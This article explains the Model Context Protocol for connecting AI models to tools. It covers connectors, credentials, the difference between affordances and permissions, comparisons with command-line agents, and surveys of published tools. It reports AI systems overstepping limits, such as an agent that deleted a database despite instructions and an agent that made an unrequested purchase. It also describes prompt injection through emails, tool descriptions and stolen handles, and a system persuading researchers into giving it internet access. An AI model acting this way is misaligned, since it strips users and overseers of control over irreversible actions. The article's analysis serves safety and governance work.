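# Open tool protocols and who tests the access they give AI models

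## How an open protocol connects a model to other people's software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside programs and data. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it needs another program to read a calendar or send an email. MCP sets the format in which such programs describe what they can do and receive requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the standard in November 2024, and its main competitors adopted it within months. Anyone can write a program that follows the standard without permission from Anthropic or any other model developer (a company that trains models).

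The host application is the program a person uses, such as a chat app or a code editor. It runs the model or reaches it over the internet, and it keeps a connection open to one or more connectors. Connectors are programs that offer tools to the model, and a tool is one named function, such as reading a file or sending an email. MCP's documents call a connector a "server", which can mislead newcomers because many connectors are small programs on the user's own laptop.

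The main argument for a common standard was that developers would have fewer integrations to write. Models had become much better at reasoning but were still cut off from the systems where people keep their data. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, attributed this to the need for a custom integration for every new data source. If ten AI applications each want to reach fifty services, developers have to write 500 separate integrations. With a shared format, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 60. OpenAI had let its models call outside functions since 2023, including through ChatGPT plug-ins, but a plug-in for one company's product did not work in another's.

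### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "move my dentist appointment" into a chat app. She has installed two connectors, one for her calendar and one for her email.

Before she types anything, the app has already asked each connector for its tools. Each connector answers with a list, and every entry holds a name, a description in ordinary English and a schema, meaning a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts. An entry from the calendar connector might look like this:

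```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Move an event in the user's calendar to a new time",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": { "type": "string" },
      "new_start": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The host application then merges the lists from all its connectors into one, as the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) describes, and adds that list to the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next words. Hosts with many connectors can instead load the tool descriptions as needed. The model does not have the code behind `update_event`, so whether it picks that tool or another depends largely on the description that the connector's author wrote.

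When the request comes in, the model writes out a call to another calendar tool, `find_events`, with "dentist" as the argument. This call is only text, so the host application has to catch it, work out which connector the tool belongs to and pass it on. The connector's code queries the calendar service and returns a result, such as "Dentist, Tuesday 14:00", with the clinic's email address in the notes. The host adds that result to the conversation, where the model reads it like any other text. The model can then call the email tool to ask the clinic for a slot on Thursday and, once the clinic has agreed, call `update_event`.

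The protocol allows for calls that fail or need more information. If the model requests a Thursday that has already passed, the connector can return an error in plain words, and the model can try again with a better date. If the calendar holds two dentist appointments, the connector can return a question for the user instead of a result. The host shows her the question and sends the original call again with her answer attached.

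By design, the calendar connector has no information about the email connector. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification on how the pieces fit together, states that connectors should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into one another. The clinic's address still got from the calendar into the email because the model copied it.

The host application determines whether the user can stop any of these calls. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. In technical standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, whereas MUST marks a requirement. A host that runs every call without asking the user can therefore still conform to the protocol.

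### Whose code and whose credentials

Up to four parties wrote the software in this example: the model developer, the maker of the host application, the author of the connector and the company that runs the calendar service. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, but often it does not. For example, a user of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, can link it to a connector from Sentry, a company that tracks software errors, and have a model from a third company work through both.

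A model can use a connector that its developer has never seen, because the list of tools arrives as text while the model is running. Nobody has to retrain the model or register the connector with the developer. When a host reaches the model through the developer's own service, the tool descriptions and results pass through the developer's computers as part of the prompt, but the connector's code does not. When the host runs a downloaded model on its own machine, the developer receives nothing. The maintainers wanted connectors to be easy to add. The architecture document's first design principle is that they "should be extremely easy to build", and the second is that people should be able to combine them freely. Because connector authors coordinate little, two connectors may each offer a tool named `search`, and the maintainers advise hosts to add a prefix to tell the tools apart.

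A connector can be local or remote, and the difference decides whose credentials it uses and how much it can reach.

A local connector runs on the user's computer. The host application starts it like any other program and exchanges messages with it directly. The connector gets the credentials it needs from that computer, for example a secret key that the user pasted into a settings file. It also runs with the same privileges as the host application, and under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, hosts should warn users about this. If the host application can open the user's tax returns, so can a connector whose only advertised tool reports the weather, unless somebody has confined it to a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the machine.

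A remote connector runs on its operator's computers and typically serves many users at once. It usually controls access with OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The connector rejects the app's first request and directs the app to a login service, where the user logs in and approves a set of permissions, called scopes, such as reading files without changing them. The app never handles the user's password. It receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. Each token is valid for only one connector, which is forbidden to pass it to another service. Some remote connectors provide access to another company's service and hold a second set of credentials for that service. In the dentist example, the clinic gets an email from the user's own account whichever kind of connector she uses.

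The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this login process optional, so a connector may accept requests without checking who is calling. That is reasonable for public weather reports but much less so for a company's customer records.

### Prompt injection

In the walk-through, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the calendar entry and the clinic's reply all reached the model as text in a single context. Prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose someone at the clinic, for fun, adds a line to the foot of its emails asking any AI assistant to answer in rhyme. The user asks when the clinic can see her, and the model reads the email and answers in rhyme.

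This happened without a break-in. The clinic has no authority to instruct her assistant, but its sentence was phrased as an instruction, and a model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's words from other text it reads. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but this does not always work. A tool description can carry an injected instruction just as well as an email can, and it enters the context before the user types anything.

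The problem is older than MCP and also affects tools built into a host application. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) argued in a March blog post that MCP makes it easier to combine tools, and that users routinely bring tools from several connectors into the same session.

### Extensions and skills

The desktop extension, one of two related formats that spread alongside connectors, is a package for installing a local connector. Setting one up by hand can mean editing a configuration file and installing other software first. An extension bundles the connector with the code it depends on and a short file of details about it, and the user installs the bundle with a click. The program that runs afterwards is still a local connector. For one-click set-up of local connectors, the maintainers' security guidance requires the host to show the exact command in full and get the user's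 approval before running it.

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions for some kind of task, and sometimes scripts. The model loads it when the task comes up. Anthropic published its format for skills as an open standard in December 2025. A skill for appointments might include an instruction to check the calendar for clashes before writing to the clinic. Skills work through the tools the model already has and don't connect to any service by themselves. If one of those tools can run code, the model can also run a skill's scripts. Skills complicate the definition of prompt injection, because a skill is often text by a stranger that the model is supposed to follow, and that text can be harmless or harmful.

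### From the launch to the 2026 revision

Two engineers at Anthropic, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP. The company released it on 25 November 2024 with ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and supported local connectors in its own desktop app. On 26 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would support MCP, which turned one company's format into a common one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) noted that this was unusual because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. OpenAI added support first to its toolkit for building agents and planned to add it to ChatGPT's desktop app later. Google joined in April. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" in a post that Neowin quoted, and by December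 Google was announcing MCP support for its own services.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public connectors and promised that the project's governance would not change, so the same maintainers kept deciding what goes into the specification.

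The protocol's largest revision so far came out on 28 July 2026. It removed the opening handshake between a host and a connector, and the session number that a remote connector could use to tie later requests together (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). Every request now carries all the information needed to process it, so an operator can spread the work over many machines and let any of them answer. Under another new rule, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a connector can ask the user a question only in reply to a call.

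Several of the changes concern logins. When a login service's reply includes its name, the host must check that name against the service it meant to use before it hands over the code it will exchange for a token. This closes a gap that could have let an attacker confuse one login service with another. A host must also keep separate credentials for each login service. The maintainers began to phase out having apps register themselves on the spot with every new login service, in favour of a document that the app's maker publishes at a fixed web address. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported before the release that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", the current draft of the OAuth login system. That overstates the change, because authorization stayed optional and the OAuth rules apply only to those who choose to implement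 it.

Because the protocol no longer has sessions, a connector that has to remember something between calls gives the model a handle, a string such as a booking number, which the model repeats in the next call. Kale (2026), an engineer who builds such systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this moves security work from the protocol to individual developers, because an attacker who obtains a handle through prompt injection holds "a valid credential". Under the official guidance, a connector must not accept a handle as proof of who is calling, and it should tie each handle to the user who received it. Kale's warning therefore applies to connectors whose developers ignore this rule and to connectors without any login. Under the specification, anyone who holds a handle for a connector without a login can use it, so the recommendation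 is to make these handles hard to guess and have them expire soon.

The security company Akamai also reached a mixed verdict. It credited the revision with removing session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from connectors, but found new openings for attack in the handles, in long-running background tasks and in the interactive pages that a connector can now display inside a chat app. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but the specification supports its main point about who must now do the security work. Host developers should show users what a tool is about to send. Connector authors must check the inputs to their tools, control access and limit how often a tool runs, but nothing in the protocol's messages lets a host application confirm that they have done any of this.

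## Affordances, capabilities and permissions

Before a user with a dentist appointment installs an email connector, the model can write a polite note to the clinic but can't send it. With the connector, the model can send the note, though the model itself hasn't changed. People often describe this as the model "gaining a capability", which hides the fact that the model's writing skill and its access to email came from different parties.

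A capability is what a model can do by its own skill, given suitable means. It comes mostly from training, so the model developer has the most influence over it. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that an AI system has available, such as an email account it can send from. Whoever installs a connector adds affordances. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in certain ways, such as emailing the user's clinic but not her boss. It can come from the user, her employer or the company that runs the account.

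### From sticks and door handles to AI systems

The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of perception. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the American psychologist James J. Gibson's 1979 book on vision, defines the affordances of an environment as everything it makes available to an animal, "either for good or ill". They depend on the animal as much as on the environment, so the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A chimpanzee behind bars can use a stick to pull in a banana, although the stick does not make the chimpanzee more intelligent. Gibson also observed that one object can have many uses, as when a stone serves as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Similarly, an AI model can use an email tool to confirm an appointment or to send the user's tax return to a stranger.

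*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) applied the idea to computer interfaces and separated an affordance from the information people have about it. A pit affords falling even when brush covers it. Gaver called an affordance hidden when nothing perceptible reveals it, and false when appearances suggest an action that is impossible, as with a handle on a locked door. If an email tool can attach any file on the computer but its description doesn't mention this, the affordance is hidden from the model. Gaver also described sequential affordances, where one action reveals the next, as when a person grasps a door handle and feels that it turns. In the dentist example, the calendar search returned the clinic's address, which the model needed to write to the clinic.

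In AI safety, an influential definition comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies and tests AI systems, published in 2023. It distinguishes three kinds of capability by how much of the surroundings they take for granted:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
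- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator, so adding them is among its reachable capabilities but not its contextual ones. Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended auditing every proposed change in affordances, and named plugins as one example.

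Affordances and capabilities are not cleanly separate for connectors. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system and point out that a model can pick up new abilities from text in its context. Installing a connector adds an affordance, but it also adds a tool description to that context, which on their definitions may slightly change the system's absolute capabilities. A skill, meaning a folder of instructions, mainly affects capabilities, and neither a skill nor a connector alters the trained model.

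Another question is how often a system must succeed before it counts as having a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a strict answer from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

### Permission as a rule and permission as a lock

Apollo Research later based policy advice on these terms in a report on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Because researchers disagree about which capabilities would lead to loss of control, and at what level, the report recommends acting on three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what a system is used for and where it runs. An army that uses a model to transcribe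 old documents takes a much smaller risk than one that uses it to choose targets.

A system's affordances and permissions may not match. For example, it may have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts, or be allowed to publish posts but have no access to the site. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances its task needs, considering every action each one could enable, and then using permissions to narrow the remaining access.

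Two incidents in the same report show why it matters who enforces a permission. One AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In both cases the system had the affordance but not the permission. An instruction such as "don't buy anything" is ordinarily called a permission, but it works only if the model follows it. The same word is used when a shop's login service issues an access token that covers browsing but not orders. That token removes the affordance, so a purchase fails whatever the model does.

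Researchers draw the line between capability and affordance in different places. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. The framework defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. It counts the tools themselves as affordances, along with the model, its instructions and its access controls. Under this definition, an email tool gives the system a new capability. Apollo's nearest equivalent would be a new contextual capability.

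Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to write rules for kinds of action, because an organisation that wrote separate rules for every tool would never finish. Many search tools do the same job, while a single connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit code. This approach suits an organisation that can see its whole system. Apollo's terms are more useful when the model, the host application and the connectors come from different parties, because they separate what the developer trained into the model from what somebody else attached to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats affordances separately from capabilities.

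### The same model with and without extra tools

Giving a model different tools changes what it can do, even if its training stays the same. With no tools, a model can explain how to reschedule a clinic appointment. With `find_events`, it can report when the appointment is. With `update_event`, it can change the calendar entry, but the clinic will still expect the patient at the original time. It can arrange a new time with the clinic only if it has an email tool, although it could already write a polite request without one.

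*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar change on 361 computer tasks. Models first worked by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The researchers then also offered the same models 158 tools. Without being retrained, OpenAI's o3 went from completing 8.3% of the tasks to 20.4% (with at most 15 steps per task), and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 40.1% to 43.3% (with up to 50 steps).

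Much of this gain probably came from saved steps. Installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard but only one tool call, a big difference under a limit of 15 steps. The model could already use the mouse to do most of what the tools did. The email case is different because the model can't send the message without access to an account, however many times it clicks.

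Extra tools can also make a model worse. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, gave the same tools to two versions of a small Qwen model on 309 tasks from the same benchmark. The version that writes out its reasoning improved from 30.5% to 34.5%, while the other fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The weaker version sometimes called tools that did not exist, and in a third of the tasks it wrongly declared that it had finished. Even the better version used a tool in only 55 tasks, and it never used one for the VLC media player, where nearly every task had a suitable tool. The two versions differ in more than their reasoning, so Fan and colleagues do not claim that reasoning caused the gap. Their result does show that the number of tools installed is a poor guide to what a model will accomplish with them.

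### When the expansion of affordances is uncoordinated

The audits that Sharkey and colleagues recommended depend on somebody proposing a change. A person who installs a connector at home on a Tuesday evening proposes nothing to anyone. The expansion of models' affordances is uncoordinated when three conditions hold together:

1. Many independent suppliers offer tools.
2. There is nobody whose approval a tool needs before people use it.
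3. Nobody knows which combinations are in use, a combination being the full set of tools available to one model in one session.

MCP satisfies the first two conditions by design. The third holds because no one sees all of the use. Host applications, and developers that run their own models, receive the lists of tools and could keep records, but each sees only part of the use. The third condition looks the easiest to change. A developer that studied the tool lists in its own traffic would remove it for that traffic, though the other two would remain.

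A company can have its computers block any connector its security team hasn't approved. Its suppliers remain as numerous and independent as before, but someone now has to approve each tool. If the company also logs the tools in every session, it knows which ones are combined. Expansion inside that company is coordinated, even if the team's checks are poor. But if employees can use unapproved connectors, the second condition still holds.

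A curated store is harder to classify because its classification depends on the host application. If the host accepts connectors only from that store, the store's reviewers must approve every connector people use. If the host accepts connectors from anywhere, a supplier the store rejects can publish on a website instead. The store's records then show what people installed from it, but not what else they run in the same session.

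A browser tool that a model developer builds into its own chat app meets none of the three conditions, because the developer is the only supplier, approves the tool itself, and can record what runs alongside it. The tool may still be the biggest single addition to the model's affordances, since it reaches every website where the user is logged in. Strangers wrote most of those websites, and the developer approved very few. Coordination means that somebody can check what is being added, but it doesn't show how much access the addition gives or how safe that access is.

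The most unusual case is a connector that an agent writes for itself during a task. This is feasible. Jia and colleagues had o3 write programs to solve benchmark tasks and package the successful ones as 72 tools, which people reviewed before the tests. An agent working alone could skip the review. If its host runs new code automatically, nobody approves the connector and nobody else needs to know it exists, so the second and third conditions hold. The first is doubtful because the model is the only supplier.

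A connector that an agent writes for itself also starts with no more access than the agent has. It can make existing affordances quicker to use, but it adds a new one only if it obtains something the agent lacked, such as a key to another account. Once someone publishes it for others to install, it becomes a connector from an independent supplier, and all three conditions apply.

### What a command line already allows

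Many programmers regard connectors as redundant because their agents can use a command line, also called a shell or terminal, where a typed command can run almost any program on the computer. Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) reproduces a post from February of that year whose writer found that MCP "provides no real-world benefit". The writer argues that models need no new protocol because they have learned command-line programs from millions of manual pages and forum answers. Zechner (2025), a software developer, similarly complained that GitHub's connector repeats what GitHub's own command-line program does, usually with worse results, but he accepted that connectors make sense where no easy command-line program exists.

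If a model with a command line or a browser can already do nearly everything, connectors add little to its affordances. That is a serious objection to worrying about connectors in particular.

The best evidence for it comes from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), by Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues at ServiceNow, a maker of business software. They tested four models on 729 office tasks in ServiceNow and two other systems, comparing ready-made connectors, a browser and a terminal for each model. The models completed 73% to 79% of the tasks with the terminal and 33% to 39% with the connectors. The browser did about as well as the terminal for most models but cost more. In one task, to order an iPad, the agent with the connector found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The terminal agent made several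 errors, worked around them and placed the order.

This was mainly because the connectors were narrow. ServiceNow's connector had 83 specialised tools, and models using it completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. The connector for ERPNext, a business management system, had seven general tools, and models using it completed from 56% to about 69%. When Bechard and colleagues gave agents one general tool that could send any request to a system's programming interface, nearly the whole gap closed. A connector can offer such a tool too, so the experiment counts against narrow connectors and shows that a broad one can provide almost as much access as a terminal.

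But "can already do" may mean only that some sequence of commands would achieve the result. Whether the model gets there depends first on credentials. The researchers gave the terminal agents access to each system, and without that access even a perfect command can be refused. Programmers easily overlook this because their computers are usually logged in to everything they work on. *MCP is Already Dying*, an opinion piece on HackerNoon, presents this as an advantage because the writer logs in once a day and the agent inherits the same permissions. Someone using a chat app on a phone has no logged-in command line for an agent to inherit, so connecting a calendar gives the model access it did not have.

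A connector can also reduce access. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, point out in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* that an agent with a shell can often read the passwords and keys stored on the machine, whereas a connector can use a key without revealing it to the agent and allow only certain actions, such as read-only database queries. Their comparison favours the connector because it sets a properly configured connector against an unrestricted shell. An administrator can restrict a shell too, and a local connector outside a sandbox runs with all the host application's privileges. The benefit also depends on the connector replacing the shell, since an agent that keeps its shell has both kinds of access.

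An agent can have the right credentials and still find an action difficult to perform. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user with two clicks in a browser. The terminal agents in Bechard's experiment sent a request to what looked like the right address and got a success message, but nothing changed because the feature relied on browser cookies. They could have captured those cookies and sent them back, but none worked that out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, out of 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Giving Sonnet both the terminal and the browser did not raise its score. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 improved on ServiceNow from 79.1% with the terminal alone to 83.0% with both.

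Ease of setup matters for people too, because someone who would never create a secret key and paste it into a settings file may well install an extension with one click.

A model's reliability can differ between two routes that offer exactly the same actions. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models the same actions as MCP tools and as typed commands, with the same software running both. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. On simulated shopping, MCP scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. The models were mostly small, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the format. The results don't show that connectors are generally better, and the household scores support the objectors. But a model's ability to perform an action by one route is weak evidence of how often it will succeed by another. Under Harding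 and Sharadin's definition, the difference in success rate can determine whether the model has the capability.

The objection holds best for a programmer whose agent has an unrestricted shell on a computer with logged-in accounts. A connector to one of those accounts adds convenience and perhaps some reliability, but checking the connector carefully leaves the much larger access through the shell unexamined. More capable models may extend the objection to other settings. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that is connected to the outside world only by a terminal for talking to researchers, and that persuades them to give it internet access. Such a system would have few affordances but very large reachable capabilities.

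Uncoordinated expansion also happens outside MCP. An agent with a shell and an internet connection can download programs from public code collections, many of which accept contributions from almost anyone. The model developer does not approve those programs, and nobody keeps track of which ones agents run together.

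## What the connectors let models do

Nobody sees all the tools in use, but many connectors have public descriptions, which anyone can collect to count what the connectors offer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) does this for 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The institute ran the project with the Bank of England, which wanted early notice of agents that can move money.

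### How Stein sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server", then added connectors from Smithery, a large registry, and from two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein dropped every project with no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 connectors. Stein took the list of tools from each project's documentation, and nobody checked that the tools worked.

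Claude then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read or search, like `find_events` in the dentist example. Reasoning tools plan, calculate or store notes. Action tools change something outside the model, like `update_event` or a tool that steers a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted samples of 100 without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with them 81% of the time.

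Claude also labelled each connector by how open its surroundings are. A narrow-purpose connector gives access to one service, such as a company's booking system, while a general-purpose connector gives access to something without fixed limits, such as the web or a whole computer. People agreed with Claude less often on this label, 72% of the time.

To rate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET includes workers' survey answers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Stein gave each tool the score of the occupation it supports, from 0 to 100, and called anything above 75 high-stakes. The score therefore describes the job, and only loosely the tool. For example, Stein found that medical tools help process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

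### More installs of tools that act

Stein could match 3,854 of the connectors to download records from NPM and PyPI, the public libraries programmers use to install JavaScript and Python packages. These records show how often people installed a connector but not which of its tools ran. Stein counted each install as one use of every tool in the connector, so installing a connector with nine editing tools and one reading tool adds nine to the action count and one to the perception count.

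By this measure, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. UK AISI's web summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%, but the paper gives 27% throughout. Among connectors from registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular services drove the early increase, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove the later one.

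Stein read each connector's documentation only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. The measured rise therefore comes from people installing different connectors. A read-only connector that gained editing tools in the summer of 2025 counts as having had them all along, so the true rise may have been larger.

What developers publish differs a good deal from what people install. These are Stein's shares for the whole period:

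| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, of any kind | 14.3% | 45.4% |

General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of these general-purpose downloads, 94% were of tools that could act, while most perception tools that people installed could reach only one service or data source.

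Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of connector downloads. A much larger study, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), found that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies categorize tools. Tang and colleagues count infrastructure, data, security, the web and AI as separate fields, and much of that would fall under IT in Stein's scheme. Their figure also covers only published tools, so it doesn't contradict the finding that programmers do most of the installing.

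Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field. Stein also found a few connectors for managing medication, filing taxes and drafting legal documents.

### Files, email, payments and whole computers

A file connector typically offers `read_file` and `write_file`. `write_file` can replace a document's contents, and whether the user can recover the old version depends on what else is on the computer. Programmers usually keep their code under version control, which stores every earlier version, so they can undo a bad edit in seconds. A folder of family photos may have no backup, and a program that deletes a file often bypasses the recycle bin.

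A typical email tool is `send_gmail_message`. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different connectors, that send messages through Gmail. Some of the projects behind them had no stars and one had 1,015, and the longest any had gone without an update was 480 days. All 18 tools let a model email anyone in the user's name, and the user can't take back a message once it has arrived. A tool that only saves drafts is much safer because the user still has to press send. Some connectors do more than handle email. A Google Workspace connector that Stein rated as high-stakes also manages who can access a company's documents. An administrator can withdraw that access later, but anyone who has already copied the files will still have them.

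Payment connectors differ most in how much they let a model do without a person. Stein's scale starts with tools that only show invoices or past payments. The second level is tools that create a payment link, which moves no money until someone pays. The third is tools that pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, where a refund or a disputed charge may recover the money. The highest is tools that pay directly. One connector for Base, a cryptocurrency network, holds the private key to the user's wallet and offers a tool called `send_transaction`, which needs no outside approval. If the model sends coins to the wrong address, the user gets them back only if the recipient returns them.

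Stein counted 47 published connectors that could carry out payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. UK AISI's summary gives 46 for January 2025 and over 1,200 for January 2026. By Stein's count, payment connectors grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, roughly in line with published tools of all kinds, which grew about 36-fold. Stein reports that downloads of payment connectors also grew, but a download doesn't show that any money moved.

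Desktop Commander, a typical connector for a whole computer, can run any command and read or write any file that the user's account can reach. Other connectors control a web browser. The two best-known, Browser Use and Microsoft's Playwright, stood out in a top ten compiled by O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice*. Both let a model click buttons and fill in forms as a person would, so it can change almost anything the user could change from the same screen. Nobody can say in advance whether the change can be undone, because the same click tool can open a menu or confirm a bank transfer. Stein argues that this makes general-purpose tools harder to govern. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious danger, but a browser tool can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware.

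The protocol lets a connector's author label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a host application could use these labels to decide when to warn the user. The labels are optional. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined 2,766 tools from connectors drawn at random from the official registry and found that 58.8% of the tools had no labels.

### Connectors written with AI help

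Outside developers were quick to supply tools. Ten days after Anthropic released MCP, one put an unofficial Google Calendar connector on GitHub. According to Stein, Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its own chat app the following April, and OpenAI did the same in August.

Coding assistants have since made connectors easier to write. Stein searched the first month of each project's history for traces of coding assistants, such as a settings file or a line crediting the assistant as co-author. In January 2025, 6% of new connectors had such traces. The share was 55% in January 2026 by UK AISI's figures, and 62% in February 2026 by Stein's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, accounted for more than two thirds of the connectors with traces.

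The method can overstate or understate AI use. A single trace is enough, so a developer who asked an assistant for one small fix counts the same as one who let it write everything. But code that a developer copies out of a chat window leaves no trace. Stein also ran a commercial detector on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85 as AI-generated, but only 24 of those 85 projects had traces of a coding assistant. Some of the other developers may have written the code themselves and asked a chatbot to describe it.

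UK AISI's conclusion that tool-making is "no longer bottlenecked by human developers" goes further than the evidence. AI assistants spread through all kinds of programming in these months, and many of these connectors might have appeared without them, only later. Still, the conclusion is plausible for a large share of connectors. A connector often does little more than translate between MCP and a service that already has a documented interface, which is routine work that a model can do in minutes.

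Growth has continued since Stein's study. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) recorded 3,510 active connectors in the official registry on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. Afsar counted 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 per day since mid-July, while another census that month, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), found 21,643. Some of the additions were probably older connectors whose developers had only just registered them. At the rate Afsar measured, reviewing each addition for half an hour would take about 17 full-time people, not counting updates to connectors already listed. A large company could afford that, but AI can further speed up the writing of connectors without shortening a careful human review.

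If models start writing their own tools as needed, the number of public tools may stop growing or shrink while models' access keeps expanding. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools would then no longer be useful.

### Published, installed and used

The largest count of published connectors comes from Tang and colleagues, who reported 368,754 listings across 17 marketplaces in October 2026. After removing duplicates, they had 124,267 separate projects with 1,328,233 tools. That is more than seven times as many tools as Stein counted, but only part of the difference is growth, because Tang and colleagues read the source code and included projects without stars.

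Many of these connectors are dead or trivial. Afsar drew 400 local connectors at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% started, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed. Some of the failures might have worked on a second try, but the result fits with *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), in which only 49.1% of 17,630 marketplace entries were valid projects. Remote connectors are harder to count. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed about 640 active ones on the open internet in July and treats that number as a minimum. An internet-wide scan in May had suggested over 21,000 addresses related to MCP.

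Even the working connectors overlap heavily. Tang and colleagues sorted the tools into 58,915 functions and found that 98.5% of tools had at least one substitute, so the variety of things models can do has grown much more slowly than the number of tools. A nineteenth tool for sending Gmail, for example, gives models no new ability, but it adds another stranger whose code might handle someone's email.

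Installs are concentrated in a few connectors. In Stein's data, the top 1% of connectors on NPM (13 connectors) accounted for 79.3% of downloads there, and the top 1% on PyPI accounted for 42.9%. This concentration is the most serious weakness in the finding about action tools, because the rise to 65% depends heavily on how Claude classified a few popular connectors. It is also mildly reassuring, because examining those 13 would cover most NPM installs, and registered companies such as Microsoft and Stripe published the connectors behind 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study.

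Later figures show a similar pattern. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page on a small tracking site, listed 78,140 connectors on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official registry. The site could measure installs for 24,806 of them and found 99 million in 30 days, about 65% of which belonged to ten listings. Two of those ten are ordinary programming packages that a listing happens to name, and the site warns readers to treat its install figures as upper limits. In November, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) reported in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that the developer kits for building MCP software had more than 700 million downloads in a month, up from 90 million a year earlier. People use those kits to build host applications as well as connectors, so the download count is an even weaker measure of what models are doing.

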